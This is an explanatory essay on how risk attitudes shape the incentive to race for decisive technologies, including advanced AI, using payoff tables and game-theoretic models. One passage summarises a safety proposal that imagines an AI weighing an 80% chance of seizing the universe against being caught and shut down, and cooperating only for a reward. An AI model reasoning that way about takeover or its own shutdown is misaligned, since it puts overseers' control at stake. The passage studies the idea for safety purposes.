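# Variance-increasing technologies and the incentive to race

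## What is a variance-increasing technology, and what counts as racing?

A variance-increasing technology makes the extreme outcomes of a contest more likely and stalemate less likely. Where two rivals would have competed to a draw, one now tends to end up with everything and the other with nothing. The idea matters in military strategy, in research competition between firms, and in any other rivalry whose parties could accept a division but might stake it on a contest. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help explain whether such a technology gives rivals more reason to race for it or to leave it alone. Much of the answer depends on how they feel about risk.

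Suppose two states each hold half of a disputed province. With their current weapons, eight in ten wars between them would end in stalemate and leave the border where it was, and each state would win the whole province in one of the other two. Engineers in both countries then see how to build a weapon that breaks through defensive lines. With that weapon in use, only two wars in ten would end in stalemate, and each state would win four. The two states would still be equally likely to win, and each state's expected share would still be half the province (0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × ½ = ½ before, and 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = ½ after). But the chance that a war gives one state the whole province would rise from 20% to 80%.

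An outcome is decisive when one side takes everything the two are contesting. It is a stalemate when each side keeps its half.

### Lotteries and attitudes to risk

Suppose a person can have either a sure $50 or a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The expected payoff of the toss, the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is also $50. A risk-neutral person values the toss at $50, so she is indifferent between the two options. A risk-averse person takes the sure $50, and might even take a sure $40 over the toss. A risk-seeking person prefers the toss.

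Economists describe these attitudes with utility, a number for how much a person values each outcome, on a scale where she always picks the option with the highest average utility. The scale has no natural units, so we can set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $100 at 1. The toss then has a utility of ½ for everyone, and a person's attitude to it depends only on her utility for the sure $50. If her utility grows with the square root of the money, the $50 has a utility of about 0.71 and she takes it. She would accept as little as $25, because $25 is a quarter of $100 and the square root of ¼ is ½. That $25 is her certainty equivalent for the toss, the sure amount she values as much as the gamble. If her utility grew with the square of the money, the $50 would have a utility of only ¼, and her certainty equivalent would be about $71.

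The square-root case shows the usual shape of risk aversion, in which utility rises with resources but at a decreasing rate. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies the same definition to AIs. The opposite shape is harder to find. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) imagined an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Such an agent would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter it could ever reach to a guarantee of half of it. Tomasik thought agents like this were rare but worth some caution.

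A gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount someone would value equally, can be far below its average outcome. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two great powers each have an even chance of total dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, while a deal would give each side 5,000. Both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so their utility is logarithmic. Under logarithmic utility, an even gamble is worth the square root of the product of its two outcomes. This gamble is therefore worth √(10,000 × 1) = 100 sure units to each power, a fiftieth of what the deal offers. The result depends heavily on the loser's single unit. If the loser kept 100 units, the gamble would be worth 1,000 with no change in either power's taste for risk.

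The new weapon in the province spreads out the possible results of a war without changing their average. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general theory in *Increasing Risk* (1970). They proved that three natural definitions of "riskier" agree when two gambles have the same average. The riskier gamble is the other one with pure noise added, it has more weight in the tails, and every risk-averse person likes it less. Ranking gambles by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, does not always agree with these definitions, since some risk-averse people may prefer the gamble with the larger variance. The rankings do agree in the province, where the weapon moves 0.6 of probability from the middle to the ends, 0.3 to each. Any state that is even mildly risk-averse therefore likes a war with the weapon less than a war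 without it.

### The model

A state that likes a war less when a weapon is used in it may still have reason to acquire the weapon, because it has to consider what its rival does. In a simple model of this choice, two rivals contest a good of size 1. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race for the technology or hold back. If both hold back, each keeps half. If at least one races, a contest follows. With probability *q*, the decisiveness of the technology, the contest is decisive; otherwise it ends in stalemate and each side keeps half. If both race, they have equal chances of winning a decisive contest. A lone racer wins it with probability *w*, which is above one half. Racing reduces a state's utility by *c*.

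*h* is the utility of a sure half, on a scale where nothing has utility 0 and everything has utility 1. It is ½ for a risk-neutral side, more than ½ for a risk-averse one and less than ½ for a risk-seeking one. Forethought's great powers have an *h* of about 0.92, and the agent that values brains quadratically in their size has an *h* of ¼.

Each payoff is an average over the possible outcomes. The last column of the table shows the payoffs for two mildly risk-averse rivals, with *q* = 0.8, *w* = 0.75, *h* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.05 (illustrative numbers, not estimates).

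| What the two sides do | Payoff to this side | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | *h* | 0.60 |
| This side races, the other holds back | *qw* + (1 − *q*)*h* − *c* | 0.67 |
| This side holds back, the other races | *q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*h* | 0.32 |
| Both race | *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*h* − *c* | 0.47 |

In the example, a side that races alone takes everything with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. With probability 0.2 it gets half, which is worth 0.6, adding 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Subtracting 0.05 for the attempt leaves an expected payoff of 0.67, compared with 0.60 if both sides hold back. The difference of 0.07 is the temptation, or what a side gains by racing when the other holds back. If the other side races, racing yields 0.47 and holding back yields 0.32, a gain of 0.15 that gives each side a defensive motive to race.

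A side that held back can still win everything, because projects fail and a state that goes to war relying on a half-finished weapon can lose to an opponent with older ones. If a technology leaves the side that held back almost no chance of winning, *w* is close to 1.

Racing means paying *c* to develop the contested technology, rather than building more of what both sides already have. Robert Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, makes the same distinction. He separates competition to be first with a technology that could give a state a sudden and large increase in capability over others, such as advanced artificial intelligence or nanotechnology, from competition to build larger numbers of existing armaments, partly because the risks are of a different kind. A state that adds a hundred tanks to a thousand is arming, but it is not racing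 in this sense. Restraint can mean slowing a programme as well as stopping it, but the model has no intermediate option, so slowing counts as restraint only if the state slows enough that its programme leads to no contest over the technology.

The name "variance-increasing" fits best when both sides race. The variance of each side's share is then *q*/4, which rises with decisiveness, while the average share stays at one half. A lone racer's average share is ½ + *q*(*w* − ½), which rises with *q*, and the variance of its share does not always rise. If *w* is 1, that variance is *q*(1 − *q*)/4, which falls once *q* passes one half and reaches zero when victory is certain. It is therefore safer to define the technology as one that makes decisive outcomes more likely and stalemates less likely than to define it by its effect on variance.

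### Three things people call variance

People also use "variance" or "risk" for three different features of a technology race, and switching between these meanings leads to mistaken arguments. All three features appear in a short 2011 abstract by Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Stuart Armstrong about a possible race between states to build advanced AI.

The abstract opens with extreme stakes because Shulman and Armstrong thought the race might be winner-take-all. They were concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their successors and progress speeds up enormously. A rival only months behind could then be many technological generations behind, and the leader might be able to disarm even a nuclear-armed opponent safely. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and gaps of that length would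 be far more than enough to decide the race if the speed-up were as large as the two supposed. By contrast, a state that lags slightly in combat drones can still deter or defend with older weapons, including nuclear ones. In the model, drones have a low *q* and an intelligence explosion has a *q* near 1. The winner-take-all claim depends on the leader's growth outrunning the spread of its discoveries to others, which Shulman and Armstrong treated as an open question for their full paper.

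Luck is distinct from the size of the stakes. Shulman and Armstrong's game-theoretic model includes random noise in development times, so the better-prepared team may finish later. This noise weakens the link between effort and result without making the prize larger. A chess match for the whole purse, by contrast, has extreme stakes but little luck. The closest thing to luck in the present model is a fall in *w* towards one half, which makes racing alone less rewarding, whereas a rise in *q* raises the lone racer's average share. A technology that is "high variance" in both senses therefore has opposing effects on that average. Luck also affects how hard rivals try, which the present model leaves out because its only choice is between racing and holding back.

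Shulman and Armstrong worried that a hurried project could cause an accident that threatened all of humanity, while only the winner would get the benefits of being first. If one side takes the whole province, its gain offsets the other's loss, but nobody gains if an accident destroys the province. The risk of such an accident therefore lowers the average outcome, so it is not a mean-preserving spread.

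The model includes only the extreme stakes. In it, an increase in "variance" always means an increase in *q*, with *w* held constant and no possibility of shared disaster.

### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is probably that *q* is the same whether one side races or both do. Two armies with the same new weapon may deadlock again, as they did with the old ones, while an army that alone has the weapon breaks through. In that case, a side that races alone gains more than the table shows.

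In the model, the technology is also useful only for winning. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that AI research brings economic and humanitarian gains at every step, and that governments would find these very hard to give up. Such gains lower *c*, and if they make it negative, a state would want the technology even without a rival. War usually harms the side that held back too, but the model applies *c* only to states that race.

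The model assumes that each side cares only about its own share. In a second essay, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) argues that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, they would have no reason to race, and he therefore lists tolerance among the ways to avoid a race. The model can also account for strong feelings about who wins. A state that dreads its rival's rule sees total defeat as much worse than an even split, which raises *h* on a scale that fixes defeat at 0 and victory at 1. A high *h* can therefore reflect fear of defeat as much as a general dislike of gambling.

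The rivals also know *q*, *w* and each other's preferences, which real governments do not. Trager's paper is about races under this kind of incomplete information. There are only two rivals, who start out equal and choose once. They cannot race a little, respond to each other's earlier choices, or make a deal. The even split that follows mutual restraint is assumed, with no explanation of what maintains it.

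### Where the question came from

Writers on AI came to the question through arms control. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) began with a disagreement over regulation. Several writers wanted governments to slow the development of software as capable as people. Their opponents answered that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman asked how the software case differed from the nuclear one. By 2011, he and Armstrong had concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, because simply developing AI could expose everyone to accident or domination. But states would also find it harder to coordinate, since AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and a state that cheated and succeeded in secret could become immune to later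 sanctions.

Neither of these pieces depends on attitudes to risk, but Tomasik's first essay does in part. He argued that risk-averse factions have even more reason than risk-neutral ones to compromise in a race for AI, and he credited Shulman with pointing out that risk aversion encourages cooperation. The closest match in Shulman's own writing is a conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, about a different rivalry, between humans and an AI system that might try to seize power. Shulman argued that most utility functions an AI might have would make it risk-averse about resources, and that it would then accept credible offers of cooperation over conflict unless it thought conflict was very likely to succeed. It is uncertain whether Tomasik had this abstract in mind.

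Anna Salamon presented the same work in a talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, and described it as mostly Shulman's. She put the argument most plainly when she said that flipping a coin for the whole universe is worse than splitting it evenly for sure. In her numerical example, an AI gives itself an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 per cent chance of being caught and shut down, but it could cooperate for a reward instead. If shutdown has a utility of 0 and the universe a utility of 1, the AI cooperates when the reward's utility is above 0.8. That reward can be a tiny part of the universe if the AI wants little. But Salamon added that the humans might break their promise. If they keep it with probability *p*, the AI cooperates only when *p* times the reward's utility is above 0.8, so no reward is large enough once *p* is 0.8 or less.

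Rival states are in a harder position than Salamon's AI, because the humans in her case already hold the reward and can offer it to the AI. A state that prefers a guaranteed half to a coin toss for the whole can get that half only if its rival also holds back, and it must choose before it knows whether the rival will.

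## Does a rarer stalemate raise the expected payoff of racing?

Suppose that neither state trusts the other to hold back, and both build the new weapon. Each is now four times as likely to win the whole province, but also four times as likely to lose it. Whether a state ends up better off depends on how it values a sure half of the province against a coin toss for all of it.

The payoff of a mutual race before costs can be rewritten to bring out the effect of *q*:

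*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*h* = *h* − *q*(*h* − ½).

If *q* is 0, every contest ends in stalemate and the payoff is *h*. If *q* is 1, each side has an even chance of winning everything and the expected payoff is ½. Between these points the expected payoff changes linearly with *q*. As *q* rises, it falls for a risk-averse side, whose *h* is above ½, rises for a risk-seeking side, whose *h* is below ½, and stays the same for a risk-neutral side.

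Between equals, every rise in *q* is a mean-preserving spread, like the one the new weapon caused in the province. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) defined such spreads by changes in the probabilities of four outcomes, but the model here has only three. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) showed that three are enough, since a four-outcome spread can be built from two three-outcome spreads, and vice versa. Their definition also made it easy to fix a mistake in the 1970 proof. The 1970 theorem therefore applies to any rise in *q*, however mild a side's aversion to risk.

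### Three attitudes to risk

The size of the effect depends heavily on the attitude. The table compares a mutual race under a technology with *q* = 0.2, the value for the old weapons in the province, with one under a technology with *q* = 0.9. All the figures exclude the cost of racing.

| Attitude to risk | Both hold back (*h*) | Both race, *q* = 0.2 | Both race, *q* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
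| Risk-neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk-averse (square-root utility) | 0.707 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Risk-seeking (squared utility) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.475 |

Utilities in different rows are not comparable, but certainty equivalents are, because they are shares of the province. For the side with square-root utility, a mutual race is worth a sure 44% of the province at *q* = 0.2 but only 27% at *q* = 0.9, although its average share is one half in both cases. For the side with squared utility, the race's value rises from a sure 55% to a sure 69%. Forethought's two great powers, which have logarithmic utility, fare much worse than the square-root side. A mutual race for their 10,000 units is worth about 2,290 sure units to each at *q* = 0.2 and about 150 at *q* = 0.9.

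The risk-seeking side may prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. With *q* = 0.9 it gets 0.475 from a mutual race and 0.25 from mutual restraint, so it prefers to race if racing costs it less than 0.225. With *q* = 0.2 the cost would have to be below 0.05. A more decisive technology can therefore lead a risk-seeking side that preferred mutual restraint to prefer a mutual race. A risk-neutral or risk-averse side prefers mutual restraint at every *q* if racing has any cost.

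### What half is worth, and what a stalemate costs

*h* can exceed one half even for a country that is not risk-averse. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) describe two countries that fight over land. The winner may take the land without its people, who flee to what is left of the loser's territory, leaving the winner with too much land for its workers and the loser with too little. The countries are risk-neutral about output, but because each extra acre adds less output than the one before, both would produce more on average by dividing the land than by fighting for all of it. Suppose that output grows with the square root of the land a country holds. Half the land then yields 71% of what the whole would, and a risk-neutral government that counts only output will rank every gamble over land as the square-root side in the table does.

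A weapon that makes a clear winner more likely can also raise the payoff of a mutual race. For example, a canal may be of little use to a state that holds only one bank, in which case *h* is close to 0 even for a cautious government. So whether a side acts as risk-averse or risk-seeking depends partly on what it is fighting over.

The model also assumes that a stalemate does no harm beyond the failure to win. This is the most plausible way it understates the appeal of decisive weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas extend their model to two periods and let a war in the first eliminate the loser. The winner then keeps all of the second period's resources and no longer needs to arm, whereas after a stalemate both sides must keep paying for their armies. Suppose guarding its half costs each state a tenth of the province's value, so that a stalemate leaves it with 0.4 rather than 0.5. A risk-neutral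 state's average payoff from a mutual race is then 0.42 at *q* = 0.2 and 0.49 at *q* = 0.9, so it does better with the more decisive technology. The square-root state still loses, as its payoff falls from 0.61 to 0.51. It would gain only if a stalemate left it with less than a quarter of the province, the sure share that it values as highly as the coin toss. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas also let war destroy part of what the two sides contest, and if decisive wars are more destructive than deadlocked ones, the extra destruction offsets at least some of the saving on armies.

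### When one side is stronger

Most rivals are unequal in strength. Suppose that when both sides race, the stronger side wins a decisive contest with probability *p*, which is above one half. A formula by Blavatsky, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain, shows how a technology could make stalemates rarer without changing *p*. It treats Nature as a third contestant with a fixed stock of arms, and the contest is a draw if Nature wins. Each contestant's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all three. For example, if the two armies have strengths of 0.15 and 0.10 and Nature has 1, the chance of a decisive outcome is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the stronger army wins 60% of decisive contests. If a new technology makes both armies 36 times as strong, their strengths are 5.4 and 3.6 and the chance of a decisive outcome rises to 0.9, but the stronger army still wins 60% of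 decisive contests.

The stronger side's average share is *qp* + (1 − *q*)/2. In this example it rises from 0.52 to 0.59, and the weaker side's falls from 0.48 to 0.41, so the change is no longer a mean-preserving spread. Among risk-neutral rivals, the technology shifts value from the weaker side to the stronger one without changing the total, because the two averages always add up to one.

Risk aversion can reverse the stronger side's gain. Its payoff before costs is *qp* + (1 − *q*)*h*, or *h* + *q*(*p* − *h*), so a higher *q* helps it only if its chance of winning, *p*, exceeds the value it puts on half, *h*. With square-root utility, *p* must exceed 0.707. At *p* = 0.6 its payoff falls from 0.69 to 0.61, even though its average share rises. At *p* = 0.8 its payoff rises from 0.73 to 0.79, while the payoff of a weaker rival with the same utility falls from 0.61 to 0.25. Salamon's AI made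 the same comparison, between an 80% chance of taking everything and the utility of a sure reward.

The rule applies to both sides, with 1 − *p* as the weaker side's chance. Two rivals with square-root utility are both worse off under a more decisive technology whenever each side's chance is between 29% and 71%. If they are only mildly risk-averse, with an *h* of 0.6, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. For the great powers with logarithmic utility, it is about 8% to 92%, so even very unequal powers could both be worse off. Both sides can gain only if their values of *h* add up to less than one, which requires at least one of them to be risk-seeking.

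That last result assumes the rivals agree about *p*, and they may not. One of Tomasik's guesses about why animals and states fight, instead of dividing things according to their chances of winning, was that the two sides estimate those chances differently. Suppose two states with square-root utility each believe they would win 80% of decisive wars. Each will expect to gain from the more decisive weapon, since 0.8 is above 0.707, but at least one of them must be wrong. Tomasik thought careful reasoners might converge on one estimate, but noted that each side may have a reason to deceive the other about its strength. This kind of overconfidence seems to me a more common problem for the argument than a taste for gambling.

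### Tomasik's case for compromise

Tomasik begins his essay on compromise with a winner-take-all fight, which in the model is a mutual race with *q* = 1. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence and, through it, the future. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each side's expected payoff from racing is 50. But the welfarists could offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't need, and to keep some of everything for diversity. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as victory, each side gets 60 for certain.

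This deal can work even if neither side dislikes risk, because the two sides care about different things and one can give up what it values little and the other values a lot. Tomasik illustrates this with two risk-neutral factions, one that wants flourishing lives and one that wants paperclips. If the first has a chance *p* of winning the universe, it values that chance as much as sure control of a fraction *p* of the universe. The factions can therefore bargain as if each already owned its fraction. The paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon, the other faction needs stars for energy, and both gain by swapping.

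The gain disappears without the swap. In a footnote, Tomasik considers a paperclip maker with twice the power of a rival that makes staples. If both are risk-neutral and neither values the other's product, they are indifferent between a sure split of two thirds to one third and a fight with those odds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach the same result for their risk-neutral rivals, who are indifferent between a winner-take-all contest and a division in proportion to their chances of winning, unless fighting destroys something. Two states that want the same province for the same reasons are closer to the paperclip and staple makers than to the ecologists and welfarists. If they are risk-neutral, compromise only saves them the resources that racing would use up.

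Risk-averse parties also gain from compromise in a way that Tomasik compares to buying insurance. In his example, an egoist mainly wants one immortal copy of herself, which requires only a tiny part of the universe. Her expected utility from compromise is roughly the chance that the compromise goes through, which may be far higher than her chance of winning the race. Garfinkel and Skaperdas prove the general result that a risk-averse side, whatever its chance of winning, prefers a sure share equal to that chance over the contest. With square-root utility and an 80% chance of winning, the stronger side gets a utility of 0.89 from a sure 80% and an expected 0.80 from the contest. Its rival gets 0.45 from a sure 20% and 0.20 from the contest. So even the stronger side from the earlier example, which gained when the technology made an even stalemate rarer, would prefer a division that reflects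 its strength.

A variance-increasing technology can add to this motive. In the model, the gain from mutual restraint over a mutual race is *q*(*h* − ½) + *c*, where the first term comes from risk. For equal rivals with square-root utility, that term rises from 0.04 at *q* = 0.2 to 0.19 at *q* = 0.9. For risk-neutral rivals, it is zero at any *q*.

Only one side needs to be risk-averse for a deal to benefit both, as Tomasik observes. Insurance companies are close to risk-neutral about ordinary losses, and both they and their customers gain from a policy. Suppose a risk-neutral state and one with square-root utility have equal chances in an all-or-nothing contest over a province. The risk-neutral state will accept any sure share above 50%, and the risk-averse one any share above 25%. A 60–40 split in favor of the risk-neutral state leaves both better off, though the risk-averse state gets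 a tenth of the province less than it would win on average by competing.

### Agents that want the coin toss

This case for compromise fails for Tomasik's agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. The agent prefers a sure share of the universe to an even chance of all of it only if the share is above about 71%. No division can give two equally matched agents of this kind that much each.

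Compromise can still work with such an agent. If its rival has square-root utility and will settle for anything above 25%, both do better with a 73–27 split than with an all-or-nothing contest at even odds. Two quadratic agents could get the lottery they want without racing, by agreeing to toss a coin. That would give each an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.475 minus the cost of racing when *q* = 0.9. This works only if the loser honours the result.

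### How far the argument reaches

Agents who prefer the gamble may be rare, but a larger group may be close to neutral. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers people whose values are linear in resources, so a second galaxy is worth as much to them as the first. Such people have an *h* of ½ and get nothing from insurance. They could still gain from trade if a "hybrid good" served both sides. For example, a society of blissful and wise beings might please both those who value only bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom. But if each view has one very specific best use for resources, Forethought thinks a compromise is unlikely to achieve much more than each side could with its own share. Similar values can even reduce the gains from trade. Two people who want to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

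Forethought also suggests that great wealth could shift people's attention to the preferences with the most slowly diminishing returns, so that even people who are risk-averse today might become nearly linear about additional resources. This is probably the strongest objection to relying on risk aversion when the stakes are very large, but its force depends on what the loser keeps. Someone whose basic needs are secure whoever wins can be linear about the rest. If defeat would leave those needs unmet, the first small share of resources is worth a great deal, and *h* stays well above one half however rich the winner might become.

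The gain from insurance is also temporary. Some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, as Forethought points out, and a race gradually removes that uncertainty. In an all-or-nothing contest, a side with square-root utility will settle for just over 25% of the prize when its chance of winning is one half. At 80% it needs 64%, and at 95% it needs about 90%. Its rival's chances fall correspondingly, so a deal may still be possible in theory, but it looks more like surrender than insurance. To get the large mutual gain that a decisive technology creates, the rivals have to make a deal before either of them is far ahead.

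A race may also be fast and careless even if every participant expects a poor payoff from it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled states that trade off the safety of a dangerous new military technology against their performance in the race to build it. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a larger chance of victory.

A low payoff from mutual racing does not by itself make either side stop. The mildly risk-averse rivals in the first section would both like a way out of a mutual race, but if one stops alone, its payoff falls from 0.47 to 0.32.

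## When does restraint hold, and when does each side race out of fear?

A state must decide whether to race without knowing what its rival will do. If the rival holds back, the state has a sure half of the province, and racing exchanges that half for a contest. If the rival races, there will be a contest either way, and racing only improves the state's chances of winning it. In the model, the state's dislike of risk matters only if the rival holds back.

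### Temptation and the defensive motive

The four payoffs from the first section make a two-by-two game. The rival's table is the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This side holds back | *h* | *q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*h* |
| This side races | *qw* + (1 − *q*)*h* − *c* | *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*h* − *c* |

In the first column, the bottom payoff minus the top one gives the temptation:

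[*qw* + (1 − *q*)*h* − *c*] − *h* = *q*(*w* − *h*) − *c*.

In the second column, the same subtraction gives the defensive motive:

[*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*h* − *c*] − [*q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*h*] = *q*(*w* − ½) − *c*.

The defensive motive to race does not depend on *h*, the utility of getting half. If the rival is racing, a stalemate is equally likely whether or not this side races, so racing only raises this side's chance of winning a decisive contest from 1 − *w* to ½. If the rival holds back, *h* does matter, because racing puts this side's half at risk. This side still gets half if the contest ends in stalemate, but if the contest is decisive, it has traded a utility of *h* for a chance *w* of getting everything.

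Risk aversion therefore weakens temptation but does not change the defensive motive. The two differ by *q*(*h* − ½), which is what a risk-averse side gains, apart from the saved cost, when both sides avoid a race. For a risk-neutral side the difference is zero, so whether it wants to race does not depend on whether the other side races.

A more decisive technology gives every side more reason to race against a rival who is racing, because a lone racer's chance of winning, *w*, is always above one half. Its effect on the temptation to race alone depends on whether *w* is above *h*, the value a side places on a sure half. If *h* is higher, a more decisive technology makes racing alone less attractive.

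These results hold for a given cost *c*, measured as a share of the gap in value between total defeat and total victory. If a government comes to dread defeat more, that gap widens, and a weapons programme with the same price becomes a smaller share of it. The government's defensive motive then grows a little, although *h* is not in the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose racing costs 0.05 and a lone racer wins 65% of decisive contests. The table compares risk-neutral rivals with rivals whose utility is the square root of their share (*h* = 0.707). In the last two rows, the lone racer wins 90% of decisive contests instead.

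| Technology | Attitude to risk | Temptation | Defensive motive | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *q* = 0.2, *w* = 0.65 | Risk-neutral | −0.02 | −0.02 | Nobody races |
| *q* = 0.2, *w* = 0.65 | Risk-averse | −0.06 | −0.02 | Nobody races |
| *q* = 0.9, *w* = 0.65 | Risk-neutral | +0.085 | +0.085 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 0.9, *w* = 0.65 | Risk-averse | −0.10 | +0.085 | Trust dilemma |
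| *q* = 0.9, *w* = 0.9 | Risk-neutral | +0.31 | +0.31 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 0.9, *w* = 0.9 | Risk-averse | +0.12 | +0.31 | Prisoner's dilemma |

At *q* = 0.2, racing against a rival that also races adds only 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to a state's expected payoff, which is less than the cost. Both kinds of rival hold back whatever the other does. When *w* is 0.65, the defensive motive becomes positive once *q* passes one third.

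At *q* = 0.9, each risk-neutral state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.45. Each would have gotten 0.50 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't help unless something makes both states keep it.

The risk-averse states get 0.71 each if both hold back. A state that races alone gets 0.61, so neither wants to be the only racer. But a state that holds back while the other races gets 0.39, compared with 0.47 if it races too. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. It has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. In one, both states hold back. In the other, both race, although each would have held back if it had been sure the other would.

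If both sides value half of what is at stake highly enough, a more decisive technology can lead to a race even though neither side is tempted to start one. The payoffs also allow both to hold back.

If a lone racer wins 90% of decisive contests (*q* = 0.9), even risk-averse rivals can be tempted to race. With square-root utility, temptation becomes positive at a *w* of about 0.76, and with milder risk aversion it does so at a lower *w*. The rivals in the first section, with *h* = 0.6, *q* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.75, were in a prisoner's dilemma. They would have been in a trust dilemma only with a *w* between about 0.56 and 0.66. Risk aversion protects against technologies that give a lone racer a modest advantage, but only weakly against those that almost guarantee victory.

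### Rivals who like risk

For a risk-seeking side, *h* is below one half, so temptation exceeds the defensive motive. Such a side may want to race if its rival holds back and to hold back if its rival races. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other. Each driver wants to keep going if the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. Chicken also has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in each, exactly one side races.

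Risk-averse and risk-neutral sides can't end up in chicken in this model, because their defensive motive is never smaller than their temptation. Chicken requires the temptation, *q*(*w* − *h*), to be greater than *c* and the defensive motive, *q*(*w* − ½), to be smaller than *c*. Suppose that half the province is worth 0.4 to each side, perhaps because it contains a canal that works best under one owner, with the cost still 0.05 and *w* still 0.65. At *q* = 0.3, racing alone yields 0.425, mutual restraint 0.40, holding back against a racer 0.385 and mutual racing 0.38.

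These rivals go through four games as the technology becomes more decisive. Below *q* = 0.2, neither races. From 0.2 to about 0.33 they are in chicken, and from there to 0.5 in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.5 they are in deadlock, where each still races whatever the other does, but both now prefer the mutual race to mutual restraint. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is also a deadlock. A player who behaves unsafely gets 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe player gets 1 against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one. The experiment becomes a social dilemma only because the risks of unsafe play accumulate over the rounds.

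When states have a strong taste for risk, one that holds back while its rival races can do better than it would under mutual restraint. With squared utility (*h* = 0.25) and *q* = 0.2, it gets 0.27 instead of 0.25, because both states enjoy the gamble that racing creates. Each would still rather race than have nobody race, but it would be happy to let the other race and bear the cost. The game is therefore Chicken in the strict sense only if *h* is above 1 − *w* as well as below one half.

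### How much trust does restraint need?

In a trust dilemma, a side should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will. Call the lowest sufficient probability the trust needed. At that probability, the expected loss from racing against a rival who holds back equals the expected gain from racing against one who races. The trust needed is therefore the defensive motive divided by the sum of the defensive motive and the size of the negative temptation. In the worked example this is 0.085/(0.085 + 0.101), or about 46%. In terms of the model, it simplifies to

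(*w* − ½ − *c*/*q*) / (*h* − ½).

By the formula, rivals need more trust to hold back as decisiveness, *q*, rises. If a lone racer's chance of winning a decisive contest, *w*, is 0.65 and utility is square-root, they need no trust below *q* = ⅓, 12% at *q* = 0.4, 46% at *q* = 0.9 and 48% at *q* = 1. Changes in *w* matter more. At *q* = 0.9, raising *w* from 0.65 to 0.70 raises the trust needed from 46% to 70%, and at a *w* of 0.75 it is 94%. Forethought's great powers, whose *h* is about 0.92, are still in a trust dilemma when *w* is 0.9, but each has to be about 80% sure that the other will hold back.

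Game theorists use a related idea, risk dominance, to choose between two equilibria. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a player's best choice leads to when she thinks the other side is equally likely to hold back or race. Restraint is risk-dominant when the trust needed is below one half, and racing is when it is above. In the worked example, restraint is narrowly risk-dominant. At *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05, rivals with square-root utility are in a trust dilemma for any *w* between 0.56 and 0.76, and racing becomes risk-dominant at the midpoint, 0.66.

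The "risk" in risk dominance is the risk of being wrong about the other player, not a taste for gambling, although a high *h* does make restraint easier to sustain. We can't use risk dominance to predict what two particular governments will do, since they have a history and can talk to each other. It is most useful as a measure of how much that history and communication have to achieve. Mutual restraint is the better equilibrium for both sides throughout the range, but in half of it two governments that knew nothing about each other would still race.

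The trust needed also depends on the assumption that a contest is equally decisive whether one side races or both do. Suppose instead that two armies with the new weapon mostly deadlock, so that *q* is 0.9 for a lone race but only 0.2 for a mutual one. The temptation of the square-root states stays at −0.10. Their defensive motive rises from 0.085 to 0.23, because racing back now usually restores the stalemate they like, and the trust needed rises from 46% to 69%. In this case risk aversion does strengthen the defensive motive. The resulting race is less harmful, since each side gets 0.62 rather than 0.47, but it is harder to avoid.

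### Which game is the AI race?

Writers on AI disagree about which of these games describes the race to build it. The common argument for racing is that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, presented this argument as a prisoner's dilemma and rejected it, partly because they think the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters suppose and partly because one country's racing makes its rivals more likely to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly denied that going fast is clearly good, even for a selfish country. Four other works give payoffs, which show exactly where they disagree.

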